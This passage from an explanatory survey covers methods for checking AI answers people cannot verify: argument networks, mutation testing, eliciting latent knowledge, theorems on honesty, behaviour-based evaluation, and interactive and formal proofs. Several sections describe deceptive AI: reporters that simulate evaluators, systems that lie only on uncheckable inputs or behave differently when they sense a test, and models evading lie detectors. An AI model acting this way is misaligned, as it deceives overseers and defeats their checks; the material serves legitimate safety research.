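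One reason to expect the results to carry over to untestable inputs is that an exception takes extra code whether or not people can check the inputs it affects. If brevity forces right answers on held-back inputs for this reason, it should do the same on untestable ones. People could test this explanation by making the held-back inputs less and less like the scored ones, for example by scoring programs on short calculations and holding back longer and longer ones. If the share of right answers stays the same, that is some reason to extrapolate, and if it falls, that is a warning against doing so.

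Such trials still cannot reproduce two features of real use. A deceptive system might detect that people can check a held-back input, answer it correctly, and give wrong answers only on inputs that nobody can check. Barstad rules this out by assuming that every system maximises its score on each request, but success in the trials does not show that the assumption is true. The trials also leave out questions that are untestable because everyone misjudges them, since people must know the right answers to mark the results. Trials could imitate this problem by using reviewers with little training and having experts mark the results, but this would reveal only mistakes that the experts can recognise.

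### Wentworth's objections

Wentworth's post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* refers to a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, in green and transparent ink. It argues that subtler failures of this kind are the default when people hand over a lot of thinking in an area they understand very poorly. In the comments, Wentworth adds the example of an uncle in the septic business who hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers. The uncle can see that the app is slow and buggy, but he could not tell which developers were competent and may not realise how much better the app could have been.

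Barstad replied that the argument networks were designed to deal with this problem. Wentworth objected that refusing to reward contradictory conclusions is not enough to make a scoring function reward truth. Barstad agreed that it is necessary but not sufficient, and relied on the restrictions to supply what was missing. But Wentworth asked why restrictions that people choose would help "in worlds where the humans themselves don't really understand what they're doing". An AI system may know when people are hard to fool, but Wentworth did not see how a person could get it to state this knowledge, or could check whether the statement was accurate.

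*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises a broader version of this worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI systems to do safety research because they do not know how to do it themselves, so the systems they train for it may repeat their mistakes.

Barstad argues that people can reward a system for producing scoring functions that use its knowledge of human judgement, without having to ask it what it knows. A function that recognises good judgement in general should prevent more contradictions per line of code than one that handles particular conclusions separately.

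People can also check their own choice of restrictions through second-level wiggle room. Suppose they think that any scoring function that meets the restrictions and has low wiggle room must rely on good judgement. An AI system can prove them wrong by submitting two such functions and two opposing arguments about the same claim, each of which scores highly under a different function. Systems could also show that a function is faulty by writing a high-scoring argument for something people can safely disprove, such as a false prediction of a program's output.

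The restrictions could mislead people without warning only if they made scoring functions right about a vast number of claims and forced them to be wrong about a few that nobody can test. Barstad thinks this is unlikely, for the same reason as with the bowl that leaks only on Sundays. The exchange ends with Barstad's replies.

They answer part of the objection, because people can notice that two scoring functions disagree about a molecular machine without understanding the machine. But people still need restrictions that are unlikely to fail together, and choosing them may take a good understanding of human error. Suppose people use five restrictions, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of letting the same error through. All five will do so only once in 100,000 cases. But if all five depend on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and they all let the error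 through when it is, the chance of an unnoticed error is at least 5 percent. Adding more restrictions that fail with the same assumption will not lower the chance below that.

### Circularity and regress

Barstad answers the objection that the proposal is circular by arguing that people can score some kinds of output much more safely than others. The objection is that if people could trust an AI system to write functions that recognise good judgement, they could presumably trust its answers to their other questions too. People may be unable to judge a plan for molecular machines, but they can measure the length of a scoring function, test its conclusions against known facts and reward other systems for finding contradictions, all without relying on the function's author to be honest.

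The charge of circularity is more serious for the programs that predict human reviewers. Every scoring function depends on these programs, but some of their predictions are about text that may be too dangerous to show to anyone. Those predictions cannot be tested, so people would first need another way to get reliable predictors. Barstad says in the exchange with Wentworth that perhaps half or more of his thinking is about dilemmas of this kind. The techniques from the previous section, such as rewarding short and shared code, are meant to help. If people use them to get the predictors, the proposal is not circular, but the argument networks will be only as reliable as those techniques.

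Requirements on requirements also risk a regress, in which each level needs another to justify it. A commenter, DirectedEvolution, suggested that people who cannot verify AI systems might at least be able to verify proposed methods of verification. Wentworth compared this to the client in the sketch hiring someone to work out how to check the drawing instead of learning about lines and colours herself. Wentworth thought the client should stop planning at higher and higher levels and draw some lines. DirectedEvolution replied that the client can at least see whether a drawing is what she wanted, while alignment offers no such easy check.

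Barstad's ladder ends because people write the top level themselves. This helps if the top level is easier to get right than the bottom one. Someone who could not say what makes a bridge design safe might still see that a requirement should not make an exception for one bridge.

However, extra levels cannot guarantee the truth. A ladder can start from any program *f* that is right throughout the testable range but wrong somewhere outside it. Level 1 accepts only programs that give the same outputs as *f*, level 2 accepts only that requirement, and so on to any height. Every program in the pool agrees with *f*, so no level leaves room for different outputs. A second ladder, built the same way, can start from a program that is right everywhere. Both ladders pass every test that people can run, and no search will find a contradiction in either, so these checks cannot reveal which one leads to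 the truth.

Nobody would build a ladder like that on purpose, but a bias shared by all the levels can have the same effect. In the leap-year example, suppose level 1 rewards the shortest program that passes, level 2 rewards the requirements that most favour brevity, and every higher level does the same. The whole ladder then leads, without contradiction, to the rule "divisible by four", which wrongly makes 2100 a leap year.

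To expose the mistake, some level would have to include a requirement based on something other than brevity. One example is that the average calendar year must be close to the solar year of about 365.2422 days. A leap year every four years gives an average of 365.25 days, while the full rule gives 365.2425. Higher levels are therefore most useful when they add requirements that are likely to fail in different ways.

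### Mutation testing

Programmers already use a simple second-level requirement. Their first-level requirement is usually a test suite, a collection of tests that a program must pass before they accept it. Mutation testing measures how well the suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with a small fault, such as an "and" changed to "or". It runs the suite on these copies, called mutants, and the suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails. The suite's mutation score is the percentage of mutants it catches, and programmers can require a minimum score before they rely on the suite.

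The full rule for leap years shows how this works. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, and either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400. Suppose a suite has 199 tests, one for each year from 1901 to 2099, and a tool produces six mutants.

| Change to the rule | Do the 199 tests catch it? | A year that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 becomes 5 | Yes | 1904 |
| "and" becomes "or" | Yes | 1901 |
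| "or divisible by 400" disappears | Yes | 2000 |
| Everything after "divisible by 4" disappears | No | 2200 |
| 400 becomes 200 | No | 2200 |
| 400 becomes 500 | No | 2400 |

The suite catches three of the six mutants, so its mutation score is 50 percent. Adding tests for 2200 and 2400 to the original 199 raises the score to 100 percent. Each mutant that the original suite missed is an example of wiggle room, because it passes all 199 tests but disagrees with the correct program about some year. If nobody could check years after 2099, the mutants would still show that the tests leave the answers for those years open, but nobody could add the missing tests.

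Some surviving mutants always give the same outputs as the original program, so no test could catch them. Programmers should leave these mutants out of the score, but no general method can always tell whether two programs agree on every input.

A high mutation score is also less reassuring when a program's author may be trying to deceive people. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward, 1978) assumes that competent programmers write programs that are nearly correct. It also argues for a "coupling effect", in which tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will catch most complicated ones too. But a dishonest author might design a fault to avoid the tests. A suite could catch every mutant with a changed number or symbol and still miss a program that gives a wrong answer only for the year 2137.

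AI systems can write mutants that are closer to the faults people worry about. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to write faults that could harm users' privacy and that existing tests miss, and then to write new tests that catch them. Meta applied the tool to 10,795 units of code from its Android apps, and it produced 9,095 mutants and 571 new tests. In trials with the Messenger and WhatsApp teams, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests but judged only 36 percent relevant to privacy.

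## The view that tests of behaviour cannot guarantee honesty

Barstad's techniques add requirements to the tests that people can run. Other researchers have asked whether tests alone could ever be enough. They conclude that a system trained on people's marks may not be honest, even if every answer people check gets the right mark and the system is as capable as it could be.

### The diamond and the camera

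Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

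Some sequences of actions would produce good footage without protecting the diamond. For example, they might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has left with the real one. People who saw the footage would approve. But the predictor could predict that footage correctly only by taking the swap or the tampering into account, so the information people need is somewhere in its calculations. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title, and the problem is how to extract it.

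An obvious approach is to train another part of the system, called the reporter, to read the predictor's calculations and answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train it on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", translates what the predictor has worked out into an answer. An evaluation simulator, which they call the "human simulator", works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer whether or not it is true. The two give the same answers as long as people judge the training cases correctly. But if the diamond is stolen and the footage still looks perfect, the honest reporter answers that the diamond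 is gone, while the evaluation simulator answers that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training cases that would separate an honest reporter from one that imitates a human observer. In one proposal, a person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who is watching. Suppose there are a hundred ways to break into the camera's software, and the observer can think of only three. If the operator uses a different one, the observer will see nothing wrong, but the operator knows what happened and can label the case correctly. A reporter that imitates this observer now scores worse, but one that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred ways, does not. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on a physical effect nobody has discovered.

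After finding similar faults in more ambitious proposals, they concluded that people probably need "information beyond the behavior" to select the honest reporter. They reject a training method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it would fail, so their argument shows that these methods could fail, but not how often.

### Diagrams of what an agent can observe

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect facts about the world, the agent's decision and the marks it receives. An arrow from one fact to another means the first influences the second, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent has that information when it answers.

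A fact is observable for the agent if an arrow runs directly from it to the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. The people who mark the answers have their own observable and latent facts. In the weather example from the first section, the agent and the people may both lack a measurement of sunshine. Sunshine influences the temperature reading, so a good agent can still make an informed guess about it. But the people can't give marks that depend directly on whether the sun was shining, because they did not observe it.

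The diagram also represents changes in conditions, such as a hotter climate or a wind gauge that jams. An agent is "robustly capable" if, under every such change, it gives the answer with the highest expected marks. No real system is this good, but assuming that an agent is rules out incompetence as the cause of any failure. Friedl and colleagues also apply their results to systems that only make predictions, such as Scientist AI, which a later section discusses.

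### When honest answers are also true

Theorem 4.1, the encouraging result from the first section, shows that in suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This is because above some level of capability, the agent's best guesses are always right.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent must have an almost accurate model of what causes what if it does almost as well as possible under a wide range of changes. "Enough information" means that only one answer is possible given what the agent observes, so a perfectly accurate model would assign that answer a probability of 1, and an almost accurate model would assign it slightly less. If the error is below one half, the right answer has a probability above one half, so it must be the agent's best guess.

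Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show why the theorem needs both conditions. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, and so will sometimes be honest but wrong. Another has perfect linesmen but believes somebody has bribed them. This referee has enough information but a bad model of the world, and so can also be honest but wrong.

An environment is "suitable" if the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects the marks only directly, not by changing the world. A public forecast of a bank run would violate the second condition, because it might cause the run.

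Marking answers for truth therefore rewards honesty if the marker is infallible, because the agent does best by giving the answer it thinks most probable. The other theorems cover fallible markers.

### Two goals that training cannot separate

Two goals can lead to the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same ways of answering are best for both under every training condition. The second goal "substantially diverges" from the first if, under some other condition, every way of answering that is best for the second is very bad for the first.

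According to their Lemma 1, if training is ambiguous between two such goals and may produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training conditions, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. To prove this, they take an agent that achieves the second goal perfectly under all conditions. In training, it also achieves the first perfectly, so its marks give no reason to reject it. In this kind of failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but uses its competence for something people did not want.

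The example of the engineer reviewing code shows how this applies to honesty. During training, the engineer can tell whether each piece of code is correct, so the diagram has an arrow from the code's correctness to the engineer's judgement. The agent then receives code whose faults the engineer would miss. The arrow disappears, and the engineer has to judge from other clues.

Suppose a function looks up names in a sorted list. It finds the middle of the list by adding two positions and halving the result. This works on every list the engineer is likely to try, so the engineer approves the function. But many programs store whole numbers in a form that cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and in a list of 1.5 billion names the sum of two positions can be larger than that, which can make the function fail. An agent whose goal is to report whether code is correct will answer "incorrect", while an agent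 whose goal is to match the engineer's judgement will answer "correct".

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the marks follow the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions but does make them under others. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Marking another million pieces of easy code would not help, because both agents would get all of them right.

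### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes "learnable" mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent can tell from its observations that the evaluator's answer will probably differ from the true one. According to Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is then a dishonest evaluation simulator, because simulating the evaluator earns the most marks.

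Suppose, for example, that the engineer approves 70 percent of programs with a certain timing fault, and the agent can recognise the fault. For these programs, the answer "correct" earns a mark 70 percent of the time and "incorrect" only 30 percent. The best-scoring agent therefore answers "correct", even though it assigns a high probability to the code being faulty. Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer instead mislabelled 10 percent of all programs at random, the honest answer would still earn a mark 90 percent of the time.

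The two theorems also show what Barstad's search for contradictions could detect. If the marks are perfect, honest agents and evaluation simulators get equal scores, so a good search could find one of each and show that they disagree about the function that looks up names. If the marks contain learnable mistakes, simulators score higher than honest agents. People who accept only the highest scorers may then find only simulators that agree with each other, and so get no warning.

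Theorem 5.1 is strict partly because it assumes perfect capability, so one rare kind of predictable mistake is enough for it to apply. Christiano and colleagues expect real training to tolerate a few mistakes. If a reporter needed only 10,000 examples to learn to be honest, they think an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. They also suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and having an AI critic point out where people may have gone wrong. Theorem 5.2 would still apply even if these measures removed every mistake from training.

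### What observers can still predict

Friedl and colleagues consider agents that understand the world correctly but may have the wrong goal. Observers who know an agent's goal can still be unsure how it will behave, because they do not know what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much observers can infer in that case.

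Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to help as many patients as possible. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each of two levels of blood pressure. Some patients then start taking a second drug, which gives them all the blood pressure level that only 40 percent of patients had before. The paper describes two models of the world that the system might have learned. Both fit everything anyone has observed, but they imply opposite treatments for patients who take the drug.

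| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, in the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, in the second model | 80% | 40% |

The models can differ because 60 percent of patients never had the new blood pressure in the data. In the first model, treatment 0 helps none of these patients once they take the drug, and in the second it helps all of them. Someone who watched the system before the drug arrived could not tell which treatment it would choose afterwards.

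Observers can sometimes rule out a choice after a known change of this kind, and Bellot and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 exactly when past behaviour allows this. In the example, treatment 1 worked for everyone who already had the new blood pressure, and treatment 0 worked for half of them. These patients make up 40 percent of the total, so they give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points across all patients. In the worst case, treatment 0 would work and treatment 1 would fail for all of the remaining 60 percent, which would put treatment 1 behind by 40 points overall. If 90 percent of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same pattern of results, treatment 1 would lead by 45 points, and the other patients could reduce the lead by at most 10. Observers could then be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. With this pattern, they can be sure whenever more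 than two thirds of patients already had the new blood pressure.

Observing behaviour in several environments narrows the possibilities further, as does knowing how causes and effects are connected. But Theorem 3 shows that past behaviour rules out nothing if observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how. Some beliefs are also impossible to infer from behaviour alone. By Theorem 5, for example, nobody can tell whether an agent considers its own decisions fair, meaning that a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group.

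All of these calculations depend on knowing something about the agent's goal. If observers assume nothing about how its real goal relates to the one they can measure, they again cannot use its past choices to rule anything out. This problem arises with an agent that might be an evaluation simulator, because its goal could differ from honest answering in exactly the cases that nobody can check.

### How far the theorems reach

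Theorem 5.2 shows that training can produce an evaluation simulator, but gives no probability that it will. The theorem would still hold if training produced honest agents 99 times out of 100.

Feedback on behaviour can help. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested many ways of making dishonest language models honest, and further training on general examples that discourage deception was among the best. But *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for tasks that people cannot supervise, and none reliably handled all three of the realistic difficulties studied.

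Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make use of the simulation of evaluators in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained language models to judge users' answers to one-digit additions, and told them each time how much the evaluator would reward them for agreeing with a wrong answer. When they then described an evaluator stricter than any in training, who gives no reward for such agreement, the models accepted wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without the descriptions. However, only six of the nine trained models learned to respond strongly to the description, although the training runs differed only in their random starting conditions. The three failures show that the same kind of feedback can succeed in one run and fail in another, but they are not examples of Theorem 5.2, because those models had not learned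 what the training rewarded.

The most important premise of Theorem 5.2 is indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as its developers know, it may produce either one. The premise therefore depends partly on what the developers know. Training by small adjustments might favour honest agents over simulators with equal marks. If someone proved that it did, the theorem would no longer apply, even though the training still marked only behaviour. The paper's summary, that no strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, is therefore a little broader than the theorem.

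The proof is short, and its premise already contains most of the conclusion, since if training may produce any capable agent, it may produce a dishonest one. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a proposal relying on good marks alone gives no reason to expect an honest agent when a dishonest one would score equally well.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its questioners divide the world into the same variables. Dropping this assumption makes the problem harder. An advanced system might represent a room as constantly changing physical fields, with nothing that corresponds neatly to a chair. If someone asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, Christiano and colleagues want an answer that distinguishes an untouched chair from a replacement chosen to look identical. An honest system would first have to find what in its own model corresponds to that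 difference. In some cases nothing may, and then it's unclear what an honest answer would be.

Systems may also behave differently because they detect signs of a test, which an evaluation simulator does not need to do. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if systems can respond to such signs, a finite set of tests may be unable to distinguish systems that behave alike during the tests but differently elsewhere. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly indicated an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. The paper stresses that tests are still good at finding faults, and suggests that people would need information from inside the system to go further.

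### Requirements on more than behaviour

Many of the proposals in this debate fall outside Theorem 5.2 because they do not treat all capable programs alike. They include Barstad's limits on code length, computation and the information that each part of a program receives, as well as demands for a proof and inspection of a network's internal calculations. Two programs can give identical answers in every test and still differ in all these respects, so such requirements can favour one over the other.

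An added requirement could favour dishonest agents. A search that always selected the evaluation simulator would not be indifferent either, so the theorem would not apply to it. People who add a requirement therefore have to show that honest agents meet it more easily than dishonest ones. Christiano and colleagues describe cases in which penalties for complexity or computing time would favour the simulator, and a later section examines how likely this is.

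The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives another example from its work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). An evaluation simulator gives the same answer about the diamond whenever the footage is the same, while an honest reporter's answer can change, because the diamond may be there in one case and gone in another. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's calculations. But a simulator could use those calculations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the footage. Its answers would then vary as the reward requires, without revealing whether the diamond was there.

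Looking inside a system can fail in a similar way if the results are used in training. Researchers have proposed "lie detectors" that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately making a false statement. If training penalises a model whenever the detector finds such signs, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by lying in a way the detector misses. *The Deception Problem* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that models can learn to evade the detector.

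## The view that each output should come with a proof

A lie detector, like most of the requirements discussed so far, is meant to help people find an honest program. Some researchers would prefer not to trust the program at all. They want each answer to come with evidence that a simple, trusted program can check, and they would use only the answers whose evidence passes. A dishonest program could still refuse to give useful answers, but it could not get people to accept false ones.

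### Checking one answer at a time

Some answers are easy to check once a program has found them. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two teams so that no two rivals play together. If the program finds a split, it can list the teams, and the teacher can check that every pair of rivals is separated. If no split exists, the program can name an odd number of pupils who form a ring, each a rival of the next. Pupils around the ring would have to alternate between the teams, which is impossible with an odd number. Such a ring exists whenever the class can't be split, so a good program can prove either answer, and the teacher does not need to know how it found the proof.

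Many other answers have no known short proof. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed "program checkers" for such cases in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1995). A checker receives an input and a program's answer, and it may also run the program on other inputs. It must almost always accept the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject the answer if it is wrong. It may do either if the answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs.

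A grant abstract on the website Grantome uses the example of networks of points joined by lines. Two networks match if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A program that claims a match can supply the relabelling, which is easy to check. A claim that two networks do not match is harder to check, because even with 20 points there are more than two billion billion relabellings to rule out.

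The checker can test this claim by tossing a coin to choose one of the two networks, shuffling its labels and asking the program whether the shuffled network matches the first. If the two networks differ, a correct program always answers correctly. If they match, the shuffled network gives no information about which one the checker chose, so the program's answer agrees with the coin only half the time. A false claim therefore has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of surviving 20 rounds. This is an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have far more.

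### Correcting a program that is usually right

A checker can show that an answer is wrong without giving the right one. For some functions, though, people can recover the right answer from a program that makes mistakes. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993), and Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) explains their method.

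Suppose people want to compute *f*(*x*), the remainder when 7 × *x* is divided by the prime number 101, for whole numbers *x* from 0 to 100. They have a program *P* that is right on 100 of these 101 inputs, or about 99 percent. Its only mistake is at 50, where it returns 0 instead of 47. Someone who needs *f*(50) should not ask for it directly. Instead, they draw a number *r* at random from 0 to 100 and compute

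*P*(50 + *r*) − *P*(*r*),

adding or subtracting 101 whenever a number falls outside the range. This works because *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* and *r*. If *r* is 20, for example, the program returns 86 for an input of 70 and 39 for an input of 20, and the difference is 47.

The result is wrong only if one of the two queries is 50, which requires *r* to be 0 or 50. The other 99 choices of *r* give the right answer, so each trial succeeds just over 98 percent of the time. The same is true for every other *x*. Since *r* is random, *x* + *r* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so neither query on its own gives the program any information about *x*, and the program cannot target a particular *x* with wrong answers.

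People can then repeat the trial 15 times with new random numbers and take the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least 8 trials are wrong. With a 2 percent chance of error in each trial, the probability of this is

Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁵⁻ᵏ for *k* from 8 to 15 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of 15. This is about one in seven billion, for any input.

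People also need a way to check that the program is right on most inputs. They could compare a random sample of its answers with answers they already know. Without known answers, they can test whether the program's answers are consistent with each other, by picking two random inputs *x* and *y* and checking that *P*(*x* + *y*) = *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*). A program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would also pass this test, so they also need to check that the answer goes up by 7 whenever the input goes up by 1.

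Warmbrand gives a pair of tests like these for multiplication with remainders. They pass programs that are wrong on at most 1 input in 864 and fail programs that are wrong on at least 1 in 16. Reaching the right verdict with 99 percent probability takes about 6,900 rounds of the first test and 192 of the second.

In this example, people could multiply by 7 themselves. The method is more useful when a function is slow to compute but its values are related in a simple way. For example, Warmbrand mentions raising a number to a very large power and taking the remainder, where people would divide one answer by the other instead of subtracting.

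### Why this rarely works for questions about the world

Self-correction gives reliable answers even on inputs nobody has checked, which is what people want from requirements in general. But it depends on three conditions that most questions about the world do not meet.

People need an equation that expresses the answer they want in terms of answers on random inputs. Mathematicians can prove that *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*) holds for every input, including untested ones, which supplies the missing premise from the first section. Nobody knows a similar equation for essays. The effect of a dangerously persuasive essay on its readers does not equal the effect of one random text minus the effect of another.

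The program must also be right on most of the whole domain, and people must be able to draw queries from all of it. If a program were right on every testable input but wrong on the other 30 percent of the domain, a single trial could be wrong up to 60 percent of the time, which would make the majority answer unreliable.

Finally, the program must stay fixed and answer each query separately. Suppose it remembers that the last query was 20 when it receives 70. It can subtract 20 from 70 to find that the person wants *f*(50), and add 5 to its second answer. If it does this every time, all 15 trials agree on an answer that is wrong by 5. People can prevent this by running separate copies of the program that cannot communicate, much as Barstad's modular code hides the real question from each part. But it is hard to see how people could completely disguise a question in ordinary language and still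 get a useful answer.

### Proofs about whole programs

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. The squares from the first section show how a proof can cover inputs that nobody tests. Suppose a program calculates the area of a square with side *s* by adding the first *s* odd numbers. After one round its total is 1, which is 1². If the total is *k*² after *k* rounds, the next round adds 2*k* + 1, and

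*k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)².

The total is therefore right after every round, and the program is right for a side of 101 or a billion as well as for sides from 1 to 100. Nobody could complete such a proof for program B, which returns 0 for sides above 100, because the statement is false at 101.

A computer can check every step of a proof like this if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. People then need to trust the checking program, which can be quite small, but not the proof's author.

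They must also trust that the proof describes the machine correctly. The argument above assumes that numbers can be as large as necessary. In the earlier example of the list of names, the computer's whole numbers could not exceed 2,147,483,647. On such a computer, the program can go wrong when the side is 46,341, because the square of that number is slightly over the limit. The proof is correct, but only for a machine with no such limit. Warmbrand mentions a related problem, that a proved program may still fail on faulty hardware.

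The work needed to write a proof used to be the most obvious obstacle. Warmbrand describes proofs of correctness as nearly always far more complex than the programs they cover. Some tools avoid writing a proof by checking every state a program can reach, but a program with 100 on/off switches can have about 10³⁰ states. AI has made proofs much easier to produce. By late 2026, AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of new theorems in research mathematics, so people can reasonably ask for a proof in many cases where writing one would once have taken experts years.

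Large neural networks are still hard to verify directly, since their behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. People can instead ask the network to write an ordinary program, together with a proof that the program meets their specification. If the proof passes the check, the program meets the specification whether or not the network is honest.

### Models that prove their own answers

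People can also train a network to prove each of its answers. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call this a self-proving model. The model gives an answer and then has to convince a verifier, which is a fixed program that people have written for one type of question. The verifier must be able to accept every right answer, given a good enough prover. It must also be "sound", which means that for every input *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every possible prover,

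Pr(the verifier accepts *y*) ≤ *s*,

where *s* is a small number. This must hold even if the prover knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power.

Soundness holds for every input, while the model's success rate at proving its answers is an average over some set of inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, a model might therefore prove far fewer of its answers, but a wrong answer would still pass with probability at most *s*. Soundness also avoids the problem in Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.2, which requires an evaluator who makes mistakes under some conditions. If the evaluator never accepts a wrong answer, an evaluation simulator has to find the right one.

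Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the proof consists of the two whole numbers −1 and 3, because

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. No wrong answer can pass this check. For example, 12 fails because it does not divide 30, and 3 fails because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6.

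They trained small networks with 6.3 million adjustable numbers on pairs of integers up to 10,000, and then tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

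The network trained on answers and proofs without intermediate steps often gave correct answers that it could not prove. A user who insisted on proofs would have had to discard nearly two fifths of its answers, almost all of them correct. When the training examples included intermediate steps, the user would have lost less than 3 percent. Networks trained with these steps also proved more answers than they could have if they had been limited to the number of steps they saw in training.

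Amit and colleagues report that it has since become common to train large language models by rewarding them when a verifier accepts their work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes such training from checking each answer the finished model gives. Checks during training may make wrong answers rarer, but they do not stop anyone from relying on a wrong answer later.

The difficult part is finding a sound verifier. Interactive proofs exist in theory for an enormous range of mathematical questions, but the prover may need an impractical amount of computation. Outside mathematics, the verifier may have no exact rule to apply. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-written verifiers, and studies verifiers that learn from training instead. A learned verifier can cover more questions, but people would then need a reason to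 trust its judgments on inputs outside its training.

A person could also act as the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers reviewers who make mistakes, whereas earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds of questioning. Real rounds may not be independent, because an engineer who has never heard of the limit on whole numbers could miss the resulting fault every time.

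Interactive proofs can also support claims about a model's average behaviour. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can check such claims with little work, using help from the model's owner, whom the auditor need not trust. In a simple version, the auditor picks 10,000 inputs at random, the owner reports whether the model's output on each is harmful, and the auditor rechecks 500 of these labels. To change the reported rate by one percentage point, the owner must falsify at least 100 labels, and the chance that the auditor misses all of them is less than 1 percent.

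This method assumes that the owner and the auditor agree on what is harmful. Couteau and colleagues prove that disagreement on a given share of inputs reduces the auditor's margin by twice that share. If the auditor wants to distinguish harm rates one percentage point apart, the method stops working once they disagree on half a percent of the inputs, which could easily happen with questions of safety or ethics. Even a successful audit covers only the average harm rate, so it does not protect someone who relies on a single answer.

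### Guarantees about effects in the world

Most of the outputs that worry people are dangerous because of their effects outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to these effects. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. As with self-proving models, it does not matter how people built the AI system or whether they understand it.

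For example, the specification for a delivery robot might be that it must never be moving while it is within half a metre of a person. In the world model, the robot travels at up to 1 metre per second and takes half a second and a quarter of a metre to stop, and people move at no more than 2 metres per second. A person can therefore move at most 1 metre closer while the robot brakes. A robot that starts braking whenever someone is 1.75 metres away meets the specification, since 1.75 − 0.25 − 1 = 0.5.

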